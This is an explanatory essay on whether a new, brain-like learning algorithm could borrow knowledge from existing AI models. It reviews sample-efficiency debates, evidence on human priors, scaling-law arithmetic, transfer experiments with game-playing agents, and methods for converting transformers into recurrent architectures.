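# Bootstrapping a new learning algorithm from existing AI models

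## What a new learning algorithm would need and what existing models could supply

A learning algorithm is a procedure that changes a system in response to data. In most of today's AI, the system is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), and the algorithm is some version of gradient descent, which measures the network's error on a batch of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The algorithm is distinct from the knowledge the network acquires. Large language models (LLMs) get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which trains them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a broad body of text. Developers then adapt the pretrained model to particular tasks.

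Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while the leading AI models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a million-fold. This gap in sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, has persuaded some researchers that a much better learning algorithm remains to be discovered. It might resemble the human brain's, and a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that runs such an algorithm is called brain-like AGI. If someone builds one, it could bootstrap from existing models, meaning it could take knowledge from them instead of starting from nothing. Those models already hold much of what people have written down.

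### Three costs

Building a capable system on a new learning algorithm has three separate requirements. Someone has to find the algorithm. The algorithm then needs a good prior, which is the built-in structure or earlier knowledge a learner brings to a task before seeing its data. Finally, the system has to learn within one "lifetime", which is a training run for a machine, or childhood and some schooling for a person.

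Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from neuroscience, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that engineers will not have to repeat evolution's search, which took hundreds of millions of years. Automated search, he says, suits things that take little compute to run and are too complicated to design by hand, such as an image classifier. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so nobody can try millions of candidates, and it works by simple, general principles that a person can think of and write down. Humans designed every learning algorithm in wide use, with automated search at most tuning a few settings. Byrnes therefore puts programmers in evolution's place, comparing the human genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to a training run, and the adult to the trained model.

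If Byrnes is right, finding the algorithm will take research, and existing models can help as researchers. Patel says the AI companies plan to automate AI research and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that the first AI to match people at AI research would probably still be worse than people at learning from small amounts of data. This kind of help speeds up the search but doesn't give the new learner any knowledge, which would have to come through its prior.

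### What a prior is worth

The cleanest measurement of a human prior comes from *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a small platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made several redrawn versions, each of which removed something a player would normally recognise but kept the rules, layout and shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, told only to finish as fast as possible.

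| What the researchers changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Textures fill the empty space, so that platforms and ladders do not stand out | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream, the ladder like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
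| As with the textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Objects, meanings, usable surfaces and similarity all hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the last version of the game, players moved almost at random, and so many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than two much more general expectations: that a distinct object is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike.

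Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, on a simpler game of the same kind. With an added bonus for curiosity, the agent needed about 4 million key presses whether or not the pictures made sense. People needed about 3,000 when the pictures made sense and 6,500 when they didn't. The agent did slow down by nearly a factor of two when similar things no longer looked similar. The researchers attributed this to its convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image. The prior that similar things look similar is therefore built into the network's structure rather than learned.

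People beat the agent by a factor of roughly 1,300 with the familiar pictures and still by about 600 without them. The experiment cannot show how much of the remaining advantage comes from priors that survive a redrawing, such as a feel for gravity and the idea that a game has a goal, and how much comes from a better learning algorithm in the player's head. Priors can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people assumed that a princess was the goal, walked straight to her and missed the hidden rewards, while an agent moving at random collected almost four times as much.

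### Did evolution supply knowledge or a way of learning?

Researchers disagree about how much of the players' expectations came from evolution. Some treat evolution as a kind of pretraining. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy did so in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes. It has no time to learn this, so he argued that evolution must have some way of encoding the equivalent of network weights in DNA. Karpathy called pretraining on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical way to build in a lot of knowledge before other kinds of training begin.

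Patel objected that the genome, which he put at three gigabytes, is too small to store the brain's connections. (Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, which strengthens his point.) He suggested that evolution supplies the algorithm that finds the knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed that some dramatic compression must be going on, with learning algorithms doing part of the work after birth. He then distinguished two things a model gets from pretraining that a new algorithm might borrow: a mass of facts, and general machinery for picking up patterns and solving problems, which he called the cognitive core. He would keep the core and discard much of the rest, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on memorized material.

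Byrnes goes further than Patel. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, initially produces signals no more useful than chance and becomes useful only by learning. These regions are not blank slates, because the genome supplies them with learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as learning rates. In *Two subsystems*, he calls them the Learning Subsystem. He calls the remaining tenth or less, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, the Steering Subsystem. It works from birth and sends the rest of the brain signals to learn from, including rewards. Byrnes can explain the zebra, because on his account any useful behaviour that an animal has not learned comes from the Steering Subsystem. Mice, for instance, have a brainstem circuit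 that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to one that makes them run. On this view, evolution resembles a search over architectures, settings and reward functions, and Byrnes rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining".

Some of his evidence is anatomical. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals, and the genome seems far too small to specify each connection. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in their wiring at a comparable site. If the fine wiring is random, anything downstream must learn how to use its output. He also relies on cortical uniformity, the hypothesis that all of the cortex runs more or less one algorithm, which would be hard to reconcile with knowledge specific to each region from birth. But neuroscientists have not settled that hypothesis, and experiments on newborns are notoriously hard to interpret, as he acknowledges.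 His strongest reason is personal experience, since assuming the idea has kept producing good explanations for years. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would reject the idea, as would the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* describes this old division as one between evolved modules and a universal learner.

Dubey and colleagues' results don't settle whether these expectations are innate or learned. They point out that infants seem to have a notion of objects by two months, group things by similarity at three to five months and recognise individual objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. This order matches how much each expectation helped their players. But even the notion of objects could still have been learned, since a two-month-old has had time to learn something.

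The two views imply different requirements for a new algorithm. If evolution did something like pretraining, a brain-like algorithm with random starting weights would lack a large store of knowledge that every human learner has at birth. It would probably perform poorly until somebody supplied a substitute, and trained models are the obvious source. If Byrnes is right, the algorithm would need an architecture, some settings and a set of reward functions, and copying a language model's weights supplies none of these. Byrnes expects engineers to take the architecture from neuroscience and write their own reward functions. The algorithm could then in principle start from random weights, as he thinks the cortex does. Borrowed knowledge might still be valuable as a substitute for childhood learning, but the algorithm would not need it to work.

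### How much of the gap could existing models fill?

Two essays from June 2026 give nearly opposite accounts of the human advantage. One is by Patel, and the other, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, appeared on the forum LessWrong under the name Samuel Knoche. Patel did not mention Knoche, but a reader contrasted the two essays.

Knoche thinks most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and predicting other people, while the machine in these comparisons usually starts with random weights. Machines with a rich starting point also learn quickly. An LLM can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This is a form of meta-learning, in which training across many tasks makes a system quick at learning new ones. In LLMs, it is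 a by-product of pretraining. Knoche also notes that recent language models have beaten *Pokémon Red*, a game that requires long, purposeful exploration. Agents without background knowledge have tended to fail at such games unless they get an extra reward for novelty.

Patel replies to arguments of this type by looking at what happens after pretraining. Even if the first trillions of tokens only catch the model up with evolution, each further skill should then take little training, and he says it does not. Companies hire hundreds of human experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria, though an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. In one common RL method, a model makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would try once or twice. This is the most important argument in either essay, because it concerns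 models that already have a prior, but there is little measurement behind it. Patel cites job advertisements and the data industry's revenue, and a firm may buy many examples because they are cheap relative to the reliability it wants, even if it does not strictly need them all.

He and Knoche also disagree about how much the child's other senses matter. Knoche calculates that a 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times the information in a leading text corpus. But Patel, and Byrnes in a comment under Knoche's post, point out that people who are blind or deaf grow up with the same general intelligence as everyone else. The volume of sensory data therefore cannot explain much.

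Then there is size. Knoche counts about 150 trillion synapses in the brain, perhaps fifteen times the rumoured parameter count of one of the largest current models, and larger models need less data. Patel answers that size can only help so much, and here the argument can be checked. Both writers rely on the scaling law from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla:

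$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, or average error in predicting the next token, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is a floor that no model's loss can go below. The researchers fitted $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the results of several hundred training runs. Training takes about $6ND$ FLOP (arithmetic operations). For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest when $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$. If the two exponents are equal, half of the avoidable loss in a model trained in this "compute-optimal" way comes from having too few parameters and half from having too little data.

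As $N$ grows without limit, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can double before the loss returns to its original value. Doubling $B/D^{\beta}$ means dividing $D$ by $2^{1/\beta}$. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) estimates both exponents at about 0.353, which reduces the data needed by a factor of 7. With the exponents originally published for Chinchilla, 0.34 and 0.28, the factor is about 8.5. Patel's "factor of ~10" is the right order of magnitude. A model only 15 times larger, as in Knoche's comparison, would need about a quarter of the data.

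*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early and that rounding had distorted the printed constants, but the corrected fit agrees with the original paper's other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) likewise treats the exponents as about equal. Patel's estimate has two other weaknesses. It assumes a compute-optimal model, with around 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now often train small models on far more than that to make them cheap to run. Such a model has more to gain from extra parameters, and at 200 tokens per parameter the same arithmetic gives a saving of nearly thirtyfold. The estimate also extrapolates to infinitely many parameters. When *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026)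 fitted the formula to small runs and tested it on bigger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew. Still, Patel puts the human advantage at between thousands and millions of times, and no reasonable adjustment to the constants produces a saving that large.

The formula also describes networks trained in one way, and the brain may learn differently. The essayist Gwern suggests in *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* that the brain is an extremely oversized network with a very high learning rate, which performs badly for a long time and then finds solutions that generalise well. No large trained model supports this hypothesis. If it were true, the brain's size would help only in combination with a different training procedure.

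Knoche suggests that the missing piece is model-based RL, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings respond and then practises using those predictions. He cites EfficientZero V2, an agent from 2024 that gets about two hours of play on each Atari game and beats the human score on 15 of 26. On *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scores 100 against roughly 70,000 for a person. Knoche attributes this to its lack of the background knowledge that Dubey and colleagues' players relied on. Byrnes doubts that such agents show much about human learning, because practice inside a learned model replaces some real experience with computation, and he would count the simulated games along with the real ones.

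Byrnes's main objection is a thought experiment in which an algorithm gets as much experience as a human learning to drive. Any general learning algorithm that exists today could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then 30 hours in a car. Byrnes argues that nobody can produce a competent driver this way, because self-driving companies would already have taken such an easy route if it worked. Knoche gives about 60% odds that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. He blames much of the trouble with real cars on their small onboard computers, but concedes that a few algorithmic ideas are missing.

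So the gap has at least two parts, and neither essay measures their sizes. One part is prior knowledge: what objects are, what keys are for, how people behave, what words mean. Existing models have a great deal of this knowledge and could supply it to a new algorithm. The other part is whatever lets a well-educated person learn something new faster than a well-pretrained model. If Patel is right about how much data today's models need, more borrowed knowledge cannot close this second part, because the models already have the knowledge and still need the data, so closing it would require a better algorithm. Model size belongs to neither part, because it depends on hardware and money. A new algorithm with knowledge borrowed from existing models would combine two advantages that no machine has so far had together.

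### Three routes for borrowing

The most direct route is to reuse an existing model's weights as the new model's initialization, the weights it has when training starts, instead of using random ones. This requires access to the weights, so developers must either own the existing model or choose an open-weight model, one whose trained weights anyone can download. The old weights must also be useful in the new system, which is harder to achieve the more its design differs from the old one.

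Distillation avoids this difficulty by training one model, the student, to match the outputs or internal states of another, the teacher, which can have a quite different architecture. Using it for a brain-like system is more complicated, because ordinary distillation is imitative learning: the student learns to produce what the teacher produces. Byrnes thinks the brain instead does predictive learning, in which a learner comes to expect what others will do, and copying them is a separate choice. A brain-like AGI might have to learn from an LLM roughly as a person learns from a book or a tutor.

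The third route is a synthetic curriculum, which is training material that a program or model generates to teach useful structure. It places the fewest requirements on the new algorithm, since any learner can take in data. Experiments are needed to show whether it transfers as much as copied weights do.

How much these routes save affects two larger questions. The first is whether borrowing from existing models would make the breakthrough more sudden. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to arrive suddenly, from a small project with modest hardware, and a stock of ready-made knowledge might shorten the time between a working algorithm and a highly capable system. The second is whether borrowing would leave the few companies and states that now hold the biggest AI computing clusters in charge of a new algorithm, or let someone with far less hardware catch up. Knoche concludes that restrictions on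 computing power will remain effective, because the likely gains in sample efficiency require more computation.

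## Game-playing agents that started from human games or from an older agent

Between 2015 and 2022, researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google trained game-playing agents that started from human games or an older agent, and compared them with agents that started from scratch. Games suit this comparison because a score or a win rate measures skill directly. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning, and each had a policy, a rule that gives the probability of taking each available action in a given situation. In Go and StarCraft II, the agents started with a policy learned from human games. In Dota 2, the policy came from an earlier version of the same agent, and in some of the Atari experiments it came from an agent of a different design.

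### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by reinforcement learning. A second network learned to predict the winner from a given position, and a tree search used both networks to look ahead during a game.

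Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, starts with random weights $\theta$ and plays against itself. A single network looks at the board and outputs move probabilities $p$ and a predicted result $v$. In every position, a search guided by the network runs 1,600 simulations and produces new move probabilities $\pi$, which are usually better than $p$ because the search has looked at what could happen next. Once the game has ended with result $z$ (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the weights to reduce

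$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, the second pulls the network's moves towards those the search selected, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network then guides a better search. In effect, the program uses only the rules of Go to produce its own expert advice for every position it meets.

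The first run lasted about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours it beat the older version 100–0 under the conditions of the original match, using 4 of Google's TPU chips while the older version used 48.

To measure how much human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained another network with the same architecture only to predict expert moves. It played better than the self-taught player at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. They concluded that learning without human examples takes "just a few more hours" and eventually reaches a much higher level.

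The 100–0 score overstates the disadvantage of training on human games, because much of the margin came from the network's design. When the researchers trained four designs on the same self-play data, a newer type of network added more than 600 points of Elo, a rating on which a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. Merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above the version that beat Lee Sedol, so these two changes could account for most of the gap.

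The imitation network also can't show whether starting from human games does lasting harm, because it had no further training after it learned to copy them. AlphaGo Master is a closer test, since it had AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learning algorithm but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after a longer run of 40 days and 29 million games, with a network twice as deep. However, Master also used handcrafted descriptions of the board, so the match can't show whether the human start did any lasting harm.

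A program can learn Go without starting from human games or an older agent. This is partly because even random play reaches the end of a game and produces a winner, and partly because the rules let a program simulate any continuation perfectly. AlphaGo Zero's designers also gave it some prior knowledge by matching the network to the grid of the board and using the fact that a rotated or reflected position is equivalent to the original. AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the same way. Byrnes, who uses AlphaZero as an analogy for brain-like AGI, says it trained on 40 million games of self-play.

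### StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources and build armies in real time, and each can see what the other is doing only within sight of their own units. An agent chooses among roughly $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the game without lookahead search.

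They illustrate why random exploration fails here with an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so the lower reward makes it less likely to try again. Aircraft would help it win only after thousands of well-chosen steps, and random exploration will almost never produce that sequence.

AlphaStar's network first learned to predict each human action in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Vinyals and colleagues then trained it further on 16,000 games won by very strong players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" bot from 87% to 96%. Imitation alone put the agent above 84% of ranked human players. Another 44 days of reinforcement learning, against a league of current and past agents, took it above 99.8%.

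Human games also shaped that second stage. Training penalized the agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation-trained network. In some games the agent also received a summary of one human player's strategy, such as the first 20 buildings and units, and earned extra reward for following it. The researchers measured each contribution in a smaller experiment, with one map, one match-up and at most 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning. The ratings below are on a different scale from those for Go, so the two can't be compared.

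| Player | Elo rating |
| --- | --- |
| Bot that never acts | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no human data | 149 |
| Easiest built-in bot | 418 |
| Built-in elite bot | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation-trained weights | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent finished well below the easiest bot in the game. An agent that started from the imitation-trained weights and then practised reached 1,020, only 84 points more than imitation alone. Adding the penalty gained another 380 points. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore came when the agent not only started from a good initialization but was also kept close to human play as it practised. Vinyals and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps many kinds of strategy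 in use throughout training. Without it, an agent could presumably forget most of what it copied.

AlphaStar learned from about 18 years of human play and then 13,300 years of self-play, according to Knoche, so the human games made up less than 0.2% of its experience. They mattered because they contained sequences of actions that self-play alone was unlikely to discover, however long it continued.

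StarCraft may still be learnable without human games. The experiment was short, and the agent without human data had only the result of each game to learn from. Other kinds of help might have worked. DeepMind (2019) started the final league only from imitation-trained agents, even though it already had agents from earlier experiments. OpenAI, in contrast, reused its earlier agents in Dota 2.

### Dota 2

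Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, each player controlling one "hero". *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI Five started from random weights, learned the game by playing against itself without using any human games, and beat the world champions in April 2019.

OpenAI Five learned a complex game without human demonstrations, but its designers supplied by hand part of what AlphaStar took from recordings. Team members who knew the game wrote a reward function that counted events such as deaths and the collection of resources, as well as winning. Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for successful training. Hand-written scripts decided which items to buy. The team also varied the training games to make rare discoveries more likely. For example, they gave a powerful creature called Roshan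 a random amount of health, so that weak early agents could sometimes kill it.

Each new version of the agent in this project started from the previous one. Over ten months, the team kept changing the network and adding inputs and actions, while the publisher kept changing the game. Training a new agent after every change would have cost too much. OpenAI instead used a method it called surgery to convert the old network into one with the new shape and the same behaviour.

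Suppose one layer computes $y = W_1x + B_1$ and the next computes $z = W_2y + B_2$, and the designers want to add units to $y$. They set

$$\hat{W}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R_1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{B}_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ R_2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \hat{W}_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are random numbers. The new units compute something arbitrary, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so $z$ stays exactly as it was. If the new units turn out to be useful, training moves the zeros to other values. New inputs can enter in the same way, with weights of zero at first.

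Other changes needed compromises. When the team doubled the network's memory layer from 2,048 to 4,096 units, setting the new weights to zero would have kept the new units identical to one another permanently, and large random weights would have made the agent play worse. The team used the largest random weights that did not noticeably harm the agent's play. They introduced new actions gradually, raising the share of training games that included them from 0% to 100%. They had no good way to remove parts of the network through surgery, so they left obsolete inputs in place and set them to constant values.

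After more than twenty surgeries, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from random weights on the final design.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Random weights, then more than twenty surgeries | Random weights, final design throughout |
| Time | 10 months | 2 months |
| Computation for updating weights | About 6.7 × 10²² FLOP | About 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Strength | Beat the world champions | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

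Rerun used about a fifth of the computation, and it was still improving when the team stopped it. The older agent had levelled off at a lower skill. (The figures leave out the computation for playing the games, which took up most of the budget in both runs.)

Surgery may still have been the right choice. Berner and colleagues estimate that a fresh two-month run after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they admit they would probably have made fewer changes. Rerun also depended on the final design and training settings, which the team had worked out by running OpenAI Five. It therefore drew heavily on the engineers' earlier work and code, but not on the earlier weights. Someone with a new learning algorithm might similarly learn more from how existing models were built than from their weights.

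It is unclear why the older agent levelled off. Surgery may not be the only cause, because the team also experimented with the agent's training settings for months and later reversed some of the changes. An accidental discovery suggests that remnants of old features can hurt performance. While debugging, a team member set to zero 128 numbers left over from an abandoned feature, and the altered agent won about 55% of its games against the original, an improvement that months of training had not produced.

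The order in which an agent encounters parts of a game can also help it learn. Rerun's skill declined when an item called Divine Rapier was available from the beginning of training, but kept rising without it. The item drops when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. OpenAI Five encountered it only after a change that made its heroes share their rewards fully. The researchers suspect this protected OpenAI Five, so the order of its redesigns may have been an accidental curriculum.

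### Atari games

Surgery works only between closely related networks. In *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to transfer skill from any agent to any other, even one with a different architecture or algorithm. This is closer to the problem of bootstrapping a new learning algorithm from existing models.

They chose a case in which copying the old agent is not enough. The old agent, or teacher, supplies a policy. The new agent, or student, is value-based, meaning it estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and picks the action with the highest estimate. A policy shows which actions the teacher prefers, but not how much reward they bring, so the student still has to learn its values.

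In the main experiment, the teacher was a standard agent called DQN that had trained on 400 million frames of each of ten Atari games, which takes a week on one GPU. The student had a budget of 10 million frames, plus a recording of the last million steps the teacher had stored. The researchers' method, QDagger, works as follows:

1. Convert the teacher's and the student's preferences into probabilities, $\pi_T$ and $\pi$, so that they can be compared even if the two networks have nothing else in common.
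2. Train the student on the recording. The loss has one part for learning values and another for matching the teacher.
3. Let the student play, and keep training it with the same loss on its own games. The teacher now gives its preferences in situations the student has got itself into, including those that follow a mistake and that the teacher's own games might never contain.
4. Reduce the weight on matching the teacher as the student's score approaches the teacher's, and set it to zero after 6 million frames.
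5. Continue with ordinary reinforcement learning.

In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}(s',a')\right)^2\right] - \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_a \pi_T(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The first part compares the student's estimate with the reward $r$ it received plus its estimate for the next situation $s'$. The factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and $\bar{Q}$ is a delayed copy of the student's own network. In practice, QDagger adds up the rewards from several steps before it uses an estimate. The second part is a distillation loss, which falls as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The formula in the paper omits the minus sign required here. The weight $\lambda_t$ is $\max(1 - G/G_T,\, 0)$ until the cutoff, where $G$ and $G_T$ are the average scores of the student and teacher.

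With 10 million frames and no teacher, the student reached about 39% of the teacher's score. With QDagger, it outscored the teacher on average and in 75% of individual runs. None of the five other methods that Agarwal and colleagues tested beat the teacher on average. Two of them also trained the student to imitate the teacher, but the student's performance dropped when the teacher's influence ended. The researchers suspect that imitation had distorted the student's value estimates, which it then had to relearn. QDagger's pretraining and play took around 11 hours, compared with a week for the teacher, but the 11 hours don't include training the teacher.

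The advantage was much smaller when the student had a better design. The researchers next passed an improved DQN's policy to an agent with a far deeper network and a stronger algorithm, Rainbow. This agent overtook its teacher within 5 million frames. Without a teacher, the same agent took only about twice as long, reaching in about 100 million frames what the taught one had reached in 50 million. The untaught agent also outperformed continued training of the old DQN within 25 million frames, so it had less to gain from a teacher.

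In a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run, the taught agent led for the first 10 million steps, but the two agents ended up performing equally well. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably a limitation of QDagger. The teaching still saved 10 to 12 hours of computing.

The researchers also tried a realistic simulation of steering balloons in the stratosphere, where the agent can only rise, sink or stay and must use the winds to move sideways. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a large distributed system. Students trained from random weights for 10 to 12 hours on one TPU never matched the teacher, but with its help one design equalled it and another surpassed it. Both still did worse than an agent that continued training from the teacher's weights. The likely reason is that the teacher had trained over a wider region than the students' simulator covered, and its weights retained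 knowledge from there that the students could not learn from its behaviour in the smaller region.

The agent DrQ learns faster than Rainbow when both start from scratch with little data, but Rainbow did better when both had a teacher. At least for these two agents, sample efficiency from a random start is a poor guide to how well an agent uses a teacher's knowledge. A brain-like algorithm could likewise be excellent at learning from its own experience and still need a new method to benefit from an old model.

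### How long to keep the teacher

The Atari and StarCraft experiments seem to conflict. In Atari, Agarwal and colleagues tried keeping the teacher's influence constant instead of gradually reducing it. The student surpassed the teacher but soon stopped improving, while the student trained with gradually reduced influence kept improving. A student that only imitated the teacher ended up about as good as the teacher. In StarCraft, AlphaStar was penalized throughout training for departing from human play, and it gained hundreds of points as a result.

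The difference probably lies in what the learner could discover on its own. The Atari experiments left out games known for difficult exploration, because DQN plays them too badly to be a useful teacher. In the remaining games, the student could discover better play than the teacher's, which was below human level in half of them. The human players AlphaStar learned from had collectively found strategies that the agent had almost no chance of rediscovering, so forgetting them hurt it more than staying close to them. A permanent penalty may still have limited AlphaStar at the highest level of play, but the published ablations did not test a penalty that faded late in training.

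### Pretrained language models as the starting point

Agarwal and colleagues listed large language models among the sources of knowledge that future methods should be able to use. Developers now routinely apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from text. In one version of this, a program checks whether the model's answer is correct and rewards the model accordingly. A reader of Knoche's essay noted in 2026 that this version went from a new idea to a central part of training for every leading model during 2025.

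The arrangement resembles AlphaStar's, with human text in place of human games, and starting from human data is just as important for exploration. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a particular 20-token answer once in $10^{100}$ attempts. Many questions have more than one acceptable answer, but a working program or a valid proof is usually far longer than 20 tokens. The untrained network would almost never earn a reward, and it could not learn without rewards. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough for practice to begin. This also helps explain the language models' success at *Pokémon Red*.

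A second reader of Knoche's essay expects developers to rely increasingly on training from a model's own attempts, including a form of distillation in which a teacher corrects what the student has just produced. QDagger's third step uses this kind of distillation for Atari. The reader predicts that training from a model's own attempts will need less data, because the feedback addresses mistakes the model makes.

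Starting from a pretrained model solves the problem of getting a first reward more convincingly than it solves poor sample efficiency. The models Patel criticises for needing so many attempts at each problem were all already pretrained.

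## Reusing a trained model's weights in a different architecture

When developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they change its training but keep its design. A new learning algorithm would probably need a different kind of network. OpenAI's surgery on its Dota 2 agent offers little guidance because it only extended a network of the same kind. Since about 2021, researchers have gone further by converting trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, into networks that process text differently. Most wanted models that need less computation on long documents, and few were trying to develop a new learning algorithm. Their results still show how much of a model's knowledge survives a change of architecture, and how much further training it takes to recover the rest.

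### From attention to a running memory

A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. For every token $t$, attention computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, all of them vectors. Its output is an average of the values of all tokens so far, weighted by how well their keys match the query:

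$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t k_s^{\top})\, v_s}{\sum_{s \le t} \exp(q_t k_s^{\top})}$$

This version is called softmax attention. The exponential lets one well-matched token dominate the average, so a transformer can retrieve a particular earlier word precisely. But it has to store the key and value of every earlier token and compare each new token with all of them. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires.

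Linear attention replaces $\exp(q_t k_s^{\top})$ with $\phi(q_t)\phi(k_s)^{\top}$, where $\phi$ is a function applied to each vector separately. The query then moves outside the sum, and the network can collect everything else in one matrix of fixed size:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \phi(k_t)^{\top} v_t, \qquad o_t = \phi(q_t)\, S_t$$

(A further division keeps the attention weights adding up to one.) The transformer has become a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a running memory, $S_t$. Each new token now takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. But a memory of fixed size has to compress what it holds, so the model recalls exact details less reliably.

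Mamba, a recurrent design from 2023, has a similar memory that can also fade:

$$h_t = \Lambda_t h_{t-1} + B_t^{\top} x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the memory, $x_t$ is the input, and $\Lambda_t$ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The network computes $\Lambda_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from each token. If $\Lambda_t$ is always 1, these equations are the same as linear attention, with $B_t$ as the key, $C_t$ as the query and $x_t$ as the value. Linear attention can therefore serve as an intermediate step between a transformer and Mamba.

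### Turning Pythia into Mamba

*Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that halfway point to convert Pythia-1B, an open-weight transformer with about a billion parameters, in two stages.

In the first stage, Moudgil and colleagues replaced softmax attention with linear attention in every layer, froze all the weights they had copied from Pythia, and trained only $\phi$, a small one-layer network. Older kinds of linear attention used a fixed formula for $\phi$, which could not reproduce the sharp peaks of softmax attention. An earlier method called Hedgehog had shown that training $\phi$ works better. Moudgil and colleagues trained $\phi$ on 1 billion tokens, until the output of each layer in the student pointed in nearly the same direction as the output of the same layer in Pythia.

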